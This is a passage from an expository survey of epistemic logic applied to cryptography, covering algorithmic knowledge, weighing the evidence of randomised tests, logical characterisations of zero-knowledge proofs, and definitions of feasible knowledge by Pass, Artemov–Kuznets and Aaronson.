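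Suppose Eve intercepts an encrypted copy of a message m, and then a second encrypted message containing the key to the first. She implicitly knows that she has m, but she cannot derive m from what she has intercepted. If she later intercepts the key to the second message, she can decrypt it to get the first key, and then use that key to recover m. She explicitly knows that she has m only after she intercepts this last key.

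In Pucella's model, derivations start from the agent's observations, which are facts it can read directly from its local state, such as which messages it has received. Konolige's deduction model simply gave each agent some initial beliefs. Observations in Pucella's model also determine implicit knowledge, because two states are indistinguishable to the agent exactly when it has the same observations in both. Observations may be wrong, but new ones never remove explicit knowledge, because the agent can still derive everything it could derive before. The model therefore does not suit agents that withdraw conclusions.

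Restricting the algorithm to inference rules gives X some laws, because each rule becomes an axiom. If a rule derives t from t₁, …, tₙ, the axiom is

(X t₁ ∧ … ∧ X tₙ) ⇒ X t.

Under the second rule above, for instance, if an agent explicitly knows it has an encrypted message and explicitly knows it has the key, then it explicitly knows it has the contents. Pucella adds three axioms that hold whatever the rules are. Here Ob(p) means the agent observes p.

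- X φ ⇒ K X φ, as for any knowledge algorithm.
- Ob(p) ⇒ X Ob(p): an agent explicitly knows what it observes.
- Ob(p) ⇒ K Ob(p): an agent implicitly knows what it observes.

Together with propositional logic and the S5 axioms for K, these axioms are complete for agents that have at least the given rules, meaning that they prove every formula that is true in all models of such agents. They can prove that an agent explicitly knows something, but not that it fails to know something because its rules are too weak, since an agent with extra rules might know it. This seriously limits their use in security, where secrecy means that the attacker does not explicitly know something. To establish secrecy, we have to check that no derivation exists, which these axioms cannot do.

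Pucella considers the problem of deciding whether a formula is true at some state of some model. Adding X does not make this problem harder. For one agent it is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions an efficient program can check, and for several agents it is PSPACE-complete, the same as for implicit knowledge alone.

If we fix the rules in advance, the problem can become arbitrarily hard, because derivations can be arbitrarily hard to find. But many useful sets of rules are "local", meaning that whenever a derivation exists, one exists that uses only expressions contained in the premises, the conclusion or the rules. A program can find such a derivation, or establish that there is none, in polynomial time. For a single agent with local rules, the problem stays NP-complete as long as the number of observations in each state is at most polynomial in the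 length of the formula. The Dolev-Yao rules are local, so a Dolev-Yao attacker can reason in polynomial time, which cryptographers count as efficient.

In 2013 Pucella judged that epistemic logic had contributed more to defining security than to verifying that protocols are secure. A program can check that a protocol never reaches a bad state by examining one run at a time, but to check what an agent knows, it must compare each run with all the others. Practical tools therefore often test simpler properties.

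### Algorithms that toss coins

An algorithm that makes random choices may return "Yes" on one attempt and "?" on the next, so X_i φ has no definite truth value. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* solves this by adding the sequence of coin tosses to the description of the state. Once the tosses are fixed, the algorithm is deterministic and X_i φ is either true or false. The logic can then express, for example, that X_i φ has a probability of at least 0.9, meaning that the toss sequences that produce a "Yes" have a total probability of at least 0.9. Halpern and Pucella also considered giving each formula a probability of being true instead of a truth value, but the probabilities of φ and ψ do not determine the probability of "φ and ψ".

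Guessing keys at random never produces a wrong "Yes", but other randomised algorithms sometimes do. A standard example is Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers. To test 77, we pick a random number a from 1 to 76. Since 76 is 4 × 19, we calculate a^19 and a^38 modulo 77. The number passes if the first result is 1, or if either result is 76, which is −1 modulo 77. With a = 2 the results are 72 and 25, so 77 fails. Primes always pass, so failing proves that 77 is not prime.

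A composite number (one that is not prime) can pass a round by luck. The number 77 passes only when a is 1 or 76, which happens with probability 2/76, or about 2.6%. The number 9 passes when a is 1 or 8, which happens with probability 2/8, or 1/4, the highest probability for any odd composite number.

We can turn the test into a knowledge algorithm that returns "Yes" to "the number is prime" if the number passes and "No" if it fails. The algorithm is not sound, because some of its "Yes" answers are wrong. Pucella calls such algorithms "almost sound". He adds that even when one rarely errs, a "Yes" does not necessarily mean that the statement is probably true.

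### What a "Yes" is worth

Halpern and Pucella treat the answer as evidence, and weigh it by how likely it would be under each hypothesis. For a statement φ and its negation, the weight that a "Yes" gives to φ is

w = P("Yes" if φ is true) / [P("Yes" if φ is true) + P("Yes" if φ is false)].

Suppose Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed, and he tosses it once. Heads has probability 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2 if it is fair, so heads gives "double-headed" a weight of 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. Tails gives it a weight of 0.

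For the primality test, the probability of a wrong "Yes" varies among composite numbers, so we get a range of weights and rely on the lowest. A prime passes with probability 1 and an odd composite number with probability at most 1/4, so one pass gives "prime" a weight of at least 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 0.8. (Halpern and Pucella use a bound of 1/2, which gives 2/3.) An odd composite number passes five independent rounds with probability at most (1/4)^5, or 1/1024, so five passes give a weight of at least 1024/1025, or about 0.999.

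If an algorithm returns "Yes" with probability at least α when φ is true and at most β when φ is false, a "Yes" gives φ a weight of at least α/(α + β). Halpern and Pucella apply this to a robot whose distance sensor reads one unit too low a quarter of the time and one unit too high another quarter. If the robot checks whether a wall is at most 10 units away, α is 3/4 and β is 1/4, so a "Yes" has a weight of at least 3/4. The same calculation works for any instrument that sometimes gives wrong readings, including a program that reads the internal activity of a neural network. But repeated readings add weight only if their errors are independent, so five readings from a sensor stuck at 8 add no more weight than one.

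A weight of 0.999 does not mean that the number is prime with probability 0.999. That also depends on how probable it was before the test. If this earlier probability was p, Bayes' rule gives the new one as

wp / [wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)].

Suppose a program picks a random odd number of 512 bits, hoping to find a prime for a cryptographic key. About 1 in 177 such numbers is prime. If the number passes the test once, the formula gives a probability of at least about 2% that it is prime. This rises to about 85% after five passes and 99.98% after ten. These figures assume the worst case, in which every composite number passes a quarter of the time. Most composite numbers of this size pass far less often.

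If instead someone hands over a number that we know to be the product of two large primes, p is 0 and stays 0 however many rounds the number passes. For a particular number of unknown origin, we may have no prior probability at all. Halpern and Pucella suggest that the agent should then work out what prior probability it would have to assume, and decide whether that assumption is reasonable. For example, a "Yes" of weight 0.999 makes a statement at least 90% probable for anyone who already thought it at least 1% probable. Fischer and Zuck's verifier was in a similar position, because it had no figure for how often cheats turn up.

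Logical omniscience is also a problem here. The range of weights covers all states compatible with Alice's local state. If that state records a prime number, the number is prime at every compatible state, so "prime" gets a weight of 1 before Alice has run any test. To explain how much evidence a knowledge algorithm's answer gives Alice, Halpern and Pucella therefore needed Hintikka's 1975 remedy, which lets her consider impossible worlds as well. The number is prime in one world and composite in the others, and the share of the values of a that expose it as composite differs among those others.

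### Choosing between four remedies

Halpern and Pucella's 2007 comparison of awareness, knowledge algorithms and impossible worlds covers a fourth remedy, the syntactic approach, which lists the formulas that the agent knows at each world. Like the other three, it can represent an agent that knows any finite set of formulas. In awareness and impossible-worlds models, requiring the agent to consider at least one genuinely possible world prevents it from knowing contradictions. The requirement has no effect on the syntactic approach or on knowledge algorithms, because a list or a program determines what the agent knows, whatever worlds it considers possible.

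Adding probability widens the difference between awareness models and models with impossible worlds, because an agent then needs at least one world to which it can assign a probability. An awareness model limits what an agent knows, but all the usual laws of probability still hold in it, including the one that gives equivalent statements the same probability. Halpern and Pucella prove that when impossible worlds are allowed, the only law about the size of probabilities that still holds is that each lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to an ordinary world in which the match is off, and 1/2 to an impossible world in which the match is both off and not off. Then "the match is off" has probability 1 and "the match is not off" has probability 1/2.

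Even where the four approaches can represent the same knowledge, the modeller has to explain the origin of something different in each: the list, the awareness set, the algorithm or the impossible worlds. Halpern and Pucella therefore hold that the choice of approach depends on why the agent's knowledge is limited in the given application. Awareness suits people who have never thought of some possible outcome of a war, and economists generally use models of this kind. Knowledge algorithms suit a protocol attacker whose methods we can write down.

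Impossible worlds are useful for modeling someone who has built a faulty picture of the situation. Suppose a university's rules allow female students to play sports but forbid female faculty members from playing. An administrator who never considered that Ann might be both a student and a faculty member will treat a world where she is both as possible, even though the rules in that world would permit and forbid her to play.

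## Zero knowledge written as a formula, 2009 to 2026

In 1988 Halpern, Moses and Tuttle described interactive proofs in terms of practical knowledge, but they did not find a formula that is true of a proof exactly when the proof is zero knowledge. Halpern, Rafael Pass and Vasumathi Raman presented such a formula in 2009. It means, roughly, that if the verifier can solve a problem after talking to the prover, it could already solve that problem beforehand.

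### The ability to generate a witness

Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, defines a system of runs. Each run starts with the prover in some initial state s and the verifier in some initial state t, and both see the problem x. The prover always follows its protocol. The verifier may run any efficient program V*, so the system contains the runs of every such program.

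Halpern and colleagues identify knowing a fact about the initial states with being able to generate a witness for it. A witness is now a value y for which R(s, t, y) holds, where R is an efficiently checkable relation. The witness relations in earlier sections involved only the problem x, but R can also involve what each party starts with. In the square-root protocol, where the prover shows that it knows a root of 23 modulo 77, R might be either of these:

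- y is a square root of 23 modulo 77.
- y is 1 if the prover's secret root is odd, and 0 if it is even.

To generate a witness, the verifier needs an algorithm. Let M be a function that assigns an efficient algorithm to every verifier program V*. The algorithm reads the verifier's local state, may toss coins, and returns a value y. The generation operator is then

G_v^(M, m, λ) R: the verifier knows that, with probability at least λ, the value M's algorithm returns at time m satisfies R.

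"Knows" has its standard meaning here, so the probability must be at least λ in every situation compatible with the verifier's local state. The verifier must have an algorithm that works, but need not be able to tell that it works. Fischer and Zuck's relative knowledge with confidence α is similar, except that a knowledge generator must never return a wrong value, while M's algorithm may return one with probability up to 1 − λ.

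### Relation hiding

A system is relation hiding if, for every efficiently checkable R and every M, there are an M′ and a negligible ε that make this formula true at time 0, for every verifier program, every probability λ and every time m:

(s is a witness for x ∧ G_v^(M, m, λ) R) ⇒ G_v^(M′, 0, λ−ε) R.

The verifier can generate at time 0 whatever it will be able to generate at time m, with almost the same probability. The loss ε may differ between verifier programs, but for each program it must be negligible in the length of x. The condition that s is a witness for x limits the formula to true statements, because a zero-knowledge proof is allowed to reveal that the statement is true.

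If the prover sent its root, 10, an M that copies this message would generate a root with probability 1. With a 1024-bit N in place of 77, M′ would have to find a root without any help, which is as hard as factoring N. So a protocol in which the prover sends its root is not relation hiding if factoring is hard.

Relation hiding also rules out much smaller leaks. Feige and Shamir, in *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols*, call a protocol witness hiding if, at the end, the verifier cannot compute any witness that it did not know at the start. Suppose the prover follows the square-root protocol and then adds that its secret root is even. The protocol is still witness hiding, because a verifier that could find a root using this remark could also have guessed "even" or "odd" and succeeded half as often. But it is not relation hiding. Before the conversation, the secret might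 be 10 or 67, and no M′ can tell whether it is odd with probability above 1/2 in both cases, whereas the verifier can always tell after the remark.

### Why relation hiding amounts to zero knowledge

Goldwasser and colleagues defined computational zero knowledge. Halpern and colleagues prove that an interactive proof has this property if and only if its system of runs is relation hiding.

The standard simulator argument shows that a zero-knowledge proof is also relation hiding. At time 0 the verifier can run M′, which runs the simulator for the verifier's own program V* and then applies M's algorithm to the simulated conversation. If M′ succeeded noticeably less often than M, a program could distinguish simulated conversations from real ones by checking the results against R. That program must have access to the prover's initial state, because R can refer to it.

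For the converse, suppose the system is relation hiding. Wang outlines a proof that constructs, for each verifier program V*, a relation R whose witnesses the verifier can generate after interacting with the prover. Relation hiding implies that the verifier can also generate them at time 0. The proof uses the algorithm that does this to build a simulator that works against every distinguisher.

R must reflect how often different conversations occur, and not only whether the verifier accepts them. Suppose that the witnesses were the conversations that the verifier accepts. After a real conversation, M could produce a witness by copying it. But M′ could produce a witness by always outputting the same conversation, in which the prover sends 25, the challenge is 0 and the reply is 5 in every round. A distinguisher would soon detect that the challenge is never 1.

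This converse provides the check that Fischer and Zuck had suggested in 1987 for any logic of zero knowledge.

### Simultaneous conversations

According to Halpern and colleagues, variants of their formula characterize concurrent zero knowledge and proofs of knowledge. *On Concurrent and Resettable Zero-Knowledge Proofs for NP*, by Kilian, Petrank and Richardson, defines a proof as concurrent zero knowledge if it remains zero knowledge when many copies run at once without coordinating their timing, as on the Internet. Dwork, Naor and Sahai warn in *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* that a prover may leak information when it takes part in several conversations at once, even if the protocol is zero knowledge when run alone.

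The square-root protocol illustrates the difficulty. When 20 rounds run one after another, the simulator guesses one challenge at a time and needs about 40 tries in all. If a verifier instead opens 20 conversations and sends no challenges until it has received u in all of them, each challenge may depend on all 20 values. The simulator then has to guess all the challenges correctly at once, which takes about a million tries. With more conversations, this simulator is no longer efficient. This removes the usual reason for believing that the conversations leak nothing, though it does not prove that they leak anything. Kilian and colleagues nevertheless constructed concurrent zero-knowledge proofs for every statement with efficiently checkable witnesses. The number of rounds in these proofs grows roughly as the square of the logarithm of the security parameter, a number that sets the level of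 security.

A natural way to express concurrent zero knowledge is to add runs with many simultaneous conversations to the system. The verifier's local state then records all these conversations, and the generation operator covers whatever the verifier can compute from them together.

### The extractor in the formula

The generation operator also applies to the prover, which lets us write an extractor into a formula. G_p^(M, m, λ) R means that the prover knows that M's algorithm, run on the prover's local state at time m, returns a witness for R with probability at least λ. In the square-root protocol, let R hold when y is a root, and let M assign to each prover program Q the algorithm M_Q that Fischer and Zuck used, which replays Q with changed challenges. Then, after t rounds, G_p^(M, t, 1−ε) R means that M_Q can obtain a root from the prover's local state with probability at least 1 − ε.

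Such an M gives each prover program its own extractor, as in Tompa and Woll's definition, one of the two that Halpern and colleagues cite. Bellare and Goldreich's definition would require more, including a single extractor that works for every prover.

### Facts without witnesses

With the generation operator, whether an agent knows a fact depends on the relation we choose for that fact. For example, if a witness that 77 is not prime is a pair of factors, an agent has to find 7 and 11 to know that 77 is not prime. If a witness is a number for which Rabin's test shows that 77 is composite, finding 2 is enough. For a 1024-bit product of two secret primes, only the second kind of witness is easy to find.

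Some facts have no convenient witness. In the protocol for proving that a number has no square root modulo N, the verifier ends up almost certain of the fact. The obvious witness is the factorization of N, which makes the fact easy to check, but the verifier cannot produce it. If the relation uses this witness, the verifier does not count as knowing the fact. Other facts, such as that a long logical formula has no solution, may have no short witness at all, and the operator then cannot express that an efficient agent knows them. X_i φ does not require a witness, because a knowledge algorithm can return "Yes" without giving one.

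This is not a problem when the aim is to characterize zero knowledge. By the theorem, if a proof gives the verifier anything it could not have simulated, there is some efficiently checkable relation whose witnesses the verifier can generate only after the conversation. The formula works less well as a general account of what it means to know a fact.

### Logics that describe the protocols

Four years after this theorem, Pucella called the relationship between zero knowledge and classical epistemic logic "essentially unexplored". He noted that possible worlds work well for distinguishing the possible from the impossible, but less well for distinguishing the easy from the difficult. He thought a satisfactory account would need a logic without logical omniscience.

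The theorem shows that the two fields can be connected, but it largely supports his diagnosis. In the generation operator, "knows" still means truth in all compatible situations, and all the computational difficulty is in the algorithm M. Pucella also mentions semantic security, a definition that logicians had not yet analysed in this way. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if an efficient program that sees an encrypted message can compute nothing about the original that it could not have computed without seeing it. Relation hiding similarly compares what the verifier can compute before and after a conversation.

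Jaramillo (2021), in *Epistemic Logics for Cryptographic Protocols and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, observes that the papers of 1988 and 2009 state what zero knowledge requires without describing particular protocols. Jaramillo models the protocols themselves in dynamic epistemic logic, where actions such as sending a message change which worlds the agents consider possible. The thesis adds probabilities to this logic and represents a simulation, including its rewinding, as another kind of action. Its main example is a proof that someone can colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no two connected points match. Every problem with efficiently checkable solutions reduces to this one, so a protocol for it covers the others too.

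Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer (2021), in *A logic of interactive proofs*, start from justification logic, which records an agent's reasons as well as what it knows. The formula t:_P α means that the prover P knows α for reason t, which might be a formal proof or a secret root. They write f_t^n for the verifier's view of a protocol run of complexity n in which the prover uses t. If the protocol works, then for every k there is an m such that, whenever n is greater than m,

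t:_P α ⇒ the probability of f_t^n:_V K_P α is at least 1 − 1/n^k.

So if the prover has a good reason for α, the run almost certainly gives the verifier V a reason to believe that the prover knows α. If t is not a reason for α, the probability that the run gives V such a reason is at most 1/n^k. In the square-root protocol, n could be the number of rounds. A cheating prover passes with probability 2^(−n), which is below 1/n³ for every n above 9, so for k = 3 we can take m = 9. The logic cannot express "for every k there is an m", so it uses a separate set of formulas for each pair of m and k.

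This logic cannot express the usual definition of zero knowledge, because it has no way to state that two reasons are indistinguishable. Lehnherr and colleagues therefore define a protocol as evidentially zero-knowledge if the verifier has only a negligible probability of learning the prover's evidence:

t:_P α ⇒ the probability of f_t^n:_V t:_P α is at most 1/n^k.

This condition is much weaker than relation hiding. A prover that reveals whether its secret root is even can still satisfy it, since the verifier does not learn the root. But the condition is stricter than zero knowledge in one respect. When solutions are easy to find, the verifier may find the prover's solution on its own, which violates the condition even if the proof is zero-knowledge. Lehnherr and colleagues prove that their axioms are sound and conjecture that the axioms of the basic logic are also complete.

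### Proofs that fit in one message

All the zero-knowledge proofs described so far require a conversation. In 1994 Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren proved that a single-message zero-knowledge proof without any trusted setup cannot be perfectly sound. Perfect soundness means that no false statement has an acceptable proof.

Relation hiding shows why. Suppose such a proof existed, and let R hold when y is an acceptable proof of x. After receiving the prover's message, the verifier can generate a witness for R by copying it. Relation hiding would then require an M′ that generates acceptable proofs before the prover has sent anything. Running M′ and checking the result would be an efficient test of whether x is true, because M′ would almost always produce an acceptable proof if x were true and could not produce one if x were false. Nobody knows such a test for logical formulas or for sudoku puzzles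 of arbitrary size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

In 2025 Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* got around this result by weakening the definition. Under the new definition, a simulator need not exist, as long as nobody can efficiently prove that there isn't one. Let L be any formal system, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of mathematics), that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can check in polynomial time. A prover is effectively zero-knowledge to L if, roughly, every proof in L that it has no simulator is longer than any polynomial in the security parameter λ.

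Suppose that Alice wants to convince Bob that a formula φ has a solution. The construction works as follows.

1. Choose a formula ψ for each λ. No ψ has a solution, but ZFC has no short proof of this.
2. Alice uses her solution to φ to write a proof that "φ or ψ has a solution". The proof has to be witness indistinguishable, meaning that a reader cannot tell which of several possible solutions she used.
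3. Bob checks the proof.

The proof is perfectly sound, because if φ or ψ has a solution and ψ does not, then φ does. Now suppose that ψ did have a solution. Anyone who had it could write the same kind of proof without knowing how to solve φ, and Bob could not tell the difference. That would be a simulator. So a short ZFC proof that there is no simulator would yield a short ZFC proof that ψ has no solution, and no such proof exists. (This step also relies on the security of witness-indistinguishable proofs, so the construction actually uses a ψ that is hard for ZFC even with that security added as an axiom.)

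### What an unprovable leak gives away

The new definition is useful because it preserves many consequences of zero knowledge. Ilango calls a security property falsifiable if we can test whether a given attacker breaks it. Witness hiding is one example, since we can give the attacker φ and Alice's proof and see whether it finds a solution. Suppose an attacker passed this test, even though ZFC has a short proof that it would fail if a simulator existed. Running the test would then give us a short proof that no simulator exists. Such a proof is impossible, so the attacker cannot pass.

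One consequence of zero knowledge no longer holds, because Bob can forward Alice's message to convince other people that φ has a solution, which he could not do before. This is exactly the ability that relation hiding detects. The argument for witness hiding does not apply here, because a simulator would prevent this only if the proof were also sound, and ZFC has no short proof that it is sound. In Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography* (2026), Ilango says that a system that nobody can prove insecure is "basically secure for all practical purposes". That is reasonable for falsifiable properties with short proofs, but it does not help Alice if she later wants to deny that she proved anything.

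The main result assumes that single-message witness-indistinguishable proofs exist, which follows from common assumptions in cryptography. It also assumes that there is no optimal proof system, meaning one whose proofs are never much longer than those of any other system. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák conjectured in 1989 that no optimal system exists, and this remains unproved. If the conjecture is true, a suitable sequence of formulas ψ exists, but the conjecture does not provide a way to find one.

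Ilango's candidate for ψ uses ZFC+, which is ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is consistent. This ψ has a solution only if a ZFC+ proof of length at most λ reaches a contradiction. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes it plausible that ZFC has no short proof that ψ has no solution. But this is not certain, because Pudlák showed that ZFC has short proofs of the corresponding statements about its own consistency.

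Even a statement that merely hasn't been proved yet might offer some protection. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces an odd number m with (3m + 1)/2. We could choose a ψ that has a solution only if some 128-bit number n takes more than 100 ln n steps to reach 1. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, an attack on the resulting proofs would amount to a proof that every 128-bit number n reaches 1 within 100 ln n steps. Ilango knew of no such proof in 2025.

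### Trusting what a theory cannot prove

In July 2026, Krajíček used mathematical logic to examine the idea in *A proof complexity perspective on effectively zero-knowledge proofs*. Krajíček defines a prover as zero knowledge relative to a theory T if T has no short proof that small simulators do not exist. Ilango's definition directly requires certain consequences of having a simulator to be true. Krajíček derives a version of this requirement from his simpler definition.

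His proof of the main theorem uses nonstandard models, which satisfy the axioms of T but also contain infinitely large numbers. In one of these models, the formula ψ for an infinitely large λ has a solution, so a simulator exists there. Such a model resembles one of Hintikka's impossible worlds. It could not be the real state of affairs, but someone limited to short proofs from T cannot rule it out.

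Krajíček also objects that a verifier or prover that reasons within T has to take the soundness of the proofs on trust. The proofs are sound only because no ψ has a solution, and T cannot prove this efficiently. To build a simulator, the verifier would need to know how the prover computes ψ, but it could then add "no ψ has a solution" to T as an axiom, and the prover would no longer be zero knowledge relative to the enlarged theory.

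The need for trust is a real drawback, since a verifier that doubts ψ has no reason to accept the proof. The new axiom is less of a concern, because it changes what the verifier can prove about simulators without giving it a new method of attack. Zero knowledge in this sense is relative to a theory, much as Fischer and Zuck's knowledge is relative to a generator. But if the original theory has a short proof that a simulator would protect Alice's solution, then her solution is safe from every efficient attacker, whatever axioms the attacker believes.

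Krajíček also describes a way to avoid having to find ψ if the prover and verifier share a random string. Part of the string selects a generator, a function that turns short strings into longer ones, and another part is a string b of 2n bits. The formula ψ now means that the generator outputs b on some input. The generator has at most 2n × 2^n outputs, so for n = 128 the probability that b is one of them is at most 2^(−120).

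Ilango describes an older method of this kind, due to Feige, Lapidot and Shamir. Their simulator chooses the shared string itself, so it can choose an input, run the generator on it, use the output as b, and use the input as a solution to ψ. Krajíček concludes that his version is zero knowledge in the usual sense if a conjecture about hard generators is true. But the two parties must now trust the shared string, and the proofs are no longer perfectly sound, because b might be one of the generator's outputs.

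## How much computation may count as knowing, 2006 to 2025

Under relation hiding, anything a verifier could compute in polynomial time before a conversation counts as something it already had, even if the computation would take a century. Logicians have a similar problem, since X_i φ can be true even if agent i's algorithm would take a century to answer "Yes". Both traditions need to distinguish knowing something from being able to find it out.

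Two cases can test where a proposal draws this line. A person who has never thought about 13 × 17 can multiply the numbers in a few seconds and get 221. A computer has a program that would take a month to find the two prime factors of a large number N, but it has not started running it. Intuitively, the person knows what 13 × 17 is, while the computer can only find out the factors of N.

The definitions so far do not distinguish the two cases. Each answer is a fact of arithmetic, so each agent knows it implicitly. Each algorithm would eventually return the right answer, so each agent also has algorithmic knowledge unless the modeller imposes a time limit. Requiring polynomial time does not distinguish the cases either, because it limits how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, and each case involves only one input.

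### Counting the steps a verifier actually takes

In *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, Pass (2006) argues that polynomial time is too generous a standard of efficiency. A program that takes n^50 steps on inputs of length n counts as efficient, although for n = 10 this is 10^50 steps. Pass imagines a dishonest verifier that takes n steps in 99% of its conversations and n^50 steps in the other 1%, depending on the messages it receives. Some earlier definitions tied the simulator's running time to the verifier's worst case, which here is n^50 steps. Under those definitions, the verifier might obtain a conversation in n steps that it would need n^50 steps to simulate alone.

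This happens with a simulator by Feige and Shamir, which runs the verifier n² times with new messages. For n = 30, the probability that the verifier is fast in all 900 runs is 0.99^900, or about 1 in 8,500, so the simulation will almost certainly include a run of 30^50 steps.

Under Pass's definition, a proof is zero knowledge with precision p if every verifier has a simulator that meets two conditions:

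- Its simulated conversations have the same probabilities as real ones. (Weaker versions require only that nobody can efficiently tell them apart.)
- To produce a conversation in which the verifier takes t steps, it takes at most p(n, t) steps.

If p(n, t) is 2t, the verifier could have produced alone, in 2t steps, whatever it sees in t steps. This bound applies to each conversation separately, so the simulation of a fast conversation must be fast even if a few other conversations are slow.

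In Pass's definition of a precise proof of knowledge, as in Tompa and Woll's definition, the extractor reads a record of the prover's run. If the verifier accepted, the extractor must output a witness in at most p(n, t) steps, where t is the number of steps the prover took in that conversation. Pass's definition thus describes what a particular prover knew in a particular conversation, unlike Bellare and Goldreich's, which depends on how often a prover would succeed over many conversations.

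Suppose the computer spends one second on such a protocol to show that it knows the factors of N. With p(n, t) = 2t, it can convince the verifier only if an extractor could find the factors in two seconds. If it first spends a month factoring N as part of the conversation, the extractor has two months. The month's work therefore counts toward what the computer knows only after the computer has done it. Strictly, this argument again needs a method that works for numbers in general.

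Pass's definition also remains useful if P = NP. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but this is unproved. If P = NP, a program could factor any number in polynomial time. A prover could then send the prime factors of N, and the proof would still be zero knowledge in the usual sense, because an efficient simulator could find the same factors. But if reading the factors took n steps and finding them took n^5, the proof would violate Pass's definition, which allows the simulator only about 2n steps.

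Pass gives the example of a researcher who discovers, after n^5 steps, a correlation between race and wealth in a public database. The researcher wants to prove this without making it easier to discover other relations in the data, such as one between race and a disease. For n = 1,000, n^5 steps take about 12 days at a billion steps per second. If the proof saved someone that much work in finding another relation, the usual definition would not count the saving, because the work is polynomial.

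A slow simulator also weakens the claim that a written record of a zero-knowledge proof cannot convince a third party. Suppose a gatekeeper who checks identities has a record that took n steps to obtain and would take n^50 steps to fake. Pass points out that a third party might reasonably accept the record as evidence that the conversation took place.

Precise proofs are harder to construct than ordinary ones. Pass shows that if a simulator can only send the verifier messages and reset it, it can achieve precision only for trivial problems. His own simulators first gather some information about how the verifier's running time varies. His general constructions also rely on standard complexity assumptions, such as the existence of functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. These assumptions would be false if P = NP, so a proof that P = NP would undermine the protocols more than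 the definition.

### Claims to know that contain enough to prove them

The formula K_i φ does not show how hard φ is to establish. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, treat this as the source of the logical omniscience problem. They note that stating Fermat's Last Theorem did not help anyone know that it was true. By contrast, the long expression that the proof assistant Coq produced for the four-colour theorem contains enough information for a computer to verify the theorem. In their view, a claim to know a formula F should contain enough information to make a proof of F feasible.

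Their test applies to a logic with a proof system whose proofs a program can check in polynomial time. A knowledge assertion A is a formula of the logic that means the agent knows some formula F, and |A| is the length of A.

- Weak test: there is a polynomial P such that, for every valid knowledge assertion A, the formula F that A is about has a proof of length at most P(|A|).
- Strong test: there is a polynomial-time algorithm, making no random choices, that constructs a proof of F from any valid knowledge assertion A about F.

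A logic that fails is logically omniscient in the sense that its agents know formulas that they could not feasibly prove.

Standard epistemic logics fail both tests under common assumptions. In S5, for example, KF is valid exactly when F is, and KF is only one symbol longer than F. If S5 passed the weak test, every logical truth of propositional logic would have a proof of polynomial length. That would imply NP = co-NP, which means roughly that whenever solutions are easy to check, the absence of a solution also has a short proof. If S5 passed the strong test, a program could find these proofs in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP. S5 therefore fails both tests if these equations are false, as most complexity theorists believe.

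Adding an operator that means "after some effort" does not help, because it does not specify how much effort. Ho Ngoc Duc proposed such a logic in 2001, and Artemov and Kuznets show that it too fails the weak test unless NP = co-NP. They then start from S4, which is S5 without negative introspection, and gradually add information to the knowledge assertions. In their first new logic, the formula K_n F means that the agent can learn F in n steps, and it has length |F| + n. If an agent needs 4 steps to learn an implication and 2 to learn its premise, it can learn the conclusion in 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 steps. A claim to know something difficult can now have a longer proof because the formula itself is longer.

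| What a knowledge assertion contains | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the formula F | Fails the weak test unless NP = co-NP, and the strong test unless P = NP |
| F and the number of steps | Passes the weak test if we measure a proof by the number of formulas in it |
| F and the arrangement of the steps | Passes the weak test even if we count every symbol |
| F, the arrangement of the steps and the axioms they start from | Passes the strong test |

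The results in the last three rows need no unproved assumptions. A program given the arrangement of the steps but not the axioms still has to guess which axiom belongs at each starting point. Adding the axioms removes the guesswork and gives a fragment of the logic of proofs, a justification logic.

The test is for evaluating logics rather than agents, but its idea also applies to the two calculations. A claim to know that 13 × 17 = 221 needs no extra information, because a program can prove it by multiplying. A claim to know that N has a prime factor below some number k should include information that makes a proof easy to construct, such as the factor itself. The computer cannot supply such information until its month of calculation is over.

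Artemov and Kuznets object that earlier approaches cannot explain why many adults can play tic-tac-toe without losing but nobody can play chess that way. The number n in K_n F distinguishes the two games, since a proof that a chess strategy never loses might take an astronomical number of steps. But the test does not specify how large n can be before F counts as something the agent could find out rather than something it knows. The approach also covers only what an agent knows outright, not what it knows on the basis of assumptions.

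### Knowing how to answer a family of questions

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggests considering families of questions instead of single facts. Knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge partly means having an algorithm that answers many questions of a certain kind in a reasonable time. He thinks much factual knowledge is similar.

The largest known prime number in 2011 was 2^43112609 − 1. A simple program would eventually find the next prime after it, but nobody would call that a known prime. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast algorithm that writes out the digits of 2^k − 1 for any k, but no similarly fast algorithm that provably finds the next prime.

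Aaronson applies the same idea to a puzzle from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since this is 40² − 3². Far fewer could name the prime factors of 1591, although the answer contains the same information. Aaronson sees no contradiction, because a person can know a fast method for multiplying without knowing one for factoring.

Aaronson uses axioms that Alan Cobham proposed in 1965 to keep logical omniscience from returning at the level of methods. An agent that knows how to compute f(x) and g(x) should also know how to compute f(g(x)), and repeated combinations might let it compute anything. Cobham's axioms start with simple functions such as addition and multiplication, and let us combine functions and repeat a computation a limited number of times. The functions built this way are exactly those that a program can compute in polynomial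 time, so an agent can have every ability that follows from the axioms and still be unable to compute most functions.

By this standard, the person knows what 13 × 17 is, because the school method is fast for numbers of any length. The computer does not know the factors of N, because no known method for ordinary computers factors numbers of every length in polynomial time. This verdict does not depend on the month of computing time. The same computer could factor 221 in a fraction of a second, but by this standard it would not know those factors either, because it would still lack a fast general method. If we restricted the family to numbers below a million, even the slowest method would count as polynomial, because its number of steps would never exceed some fixed limit.

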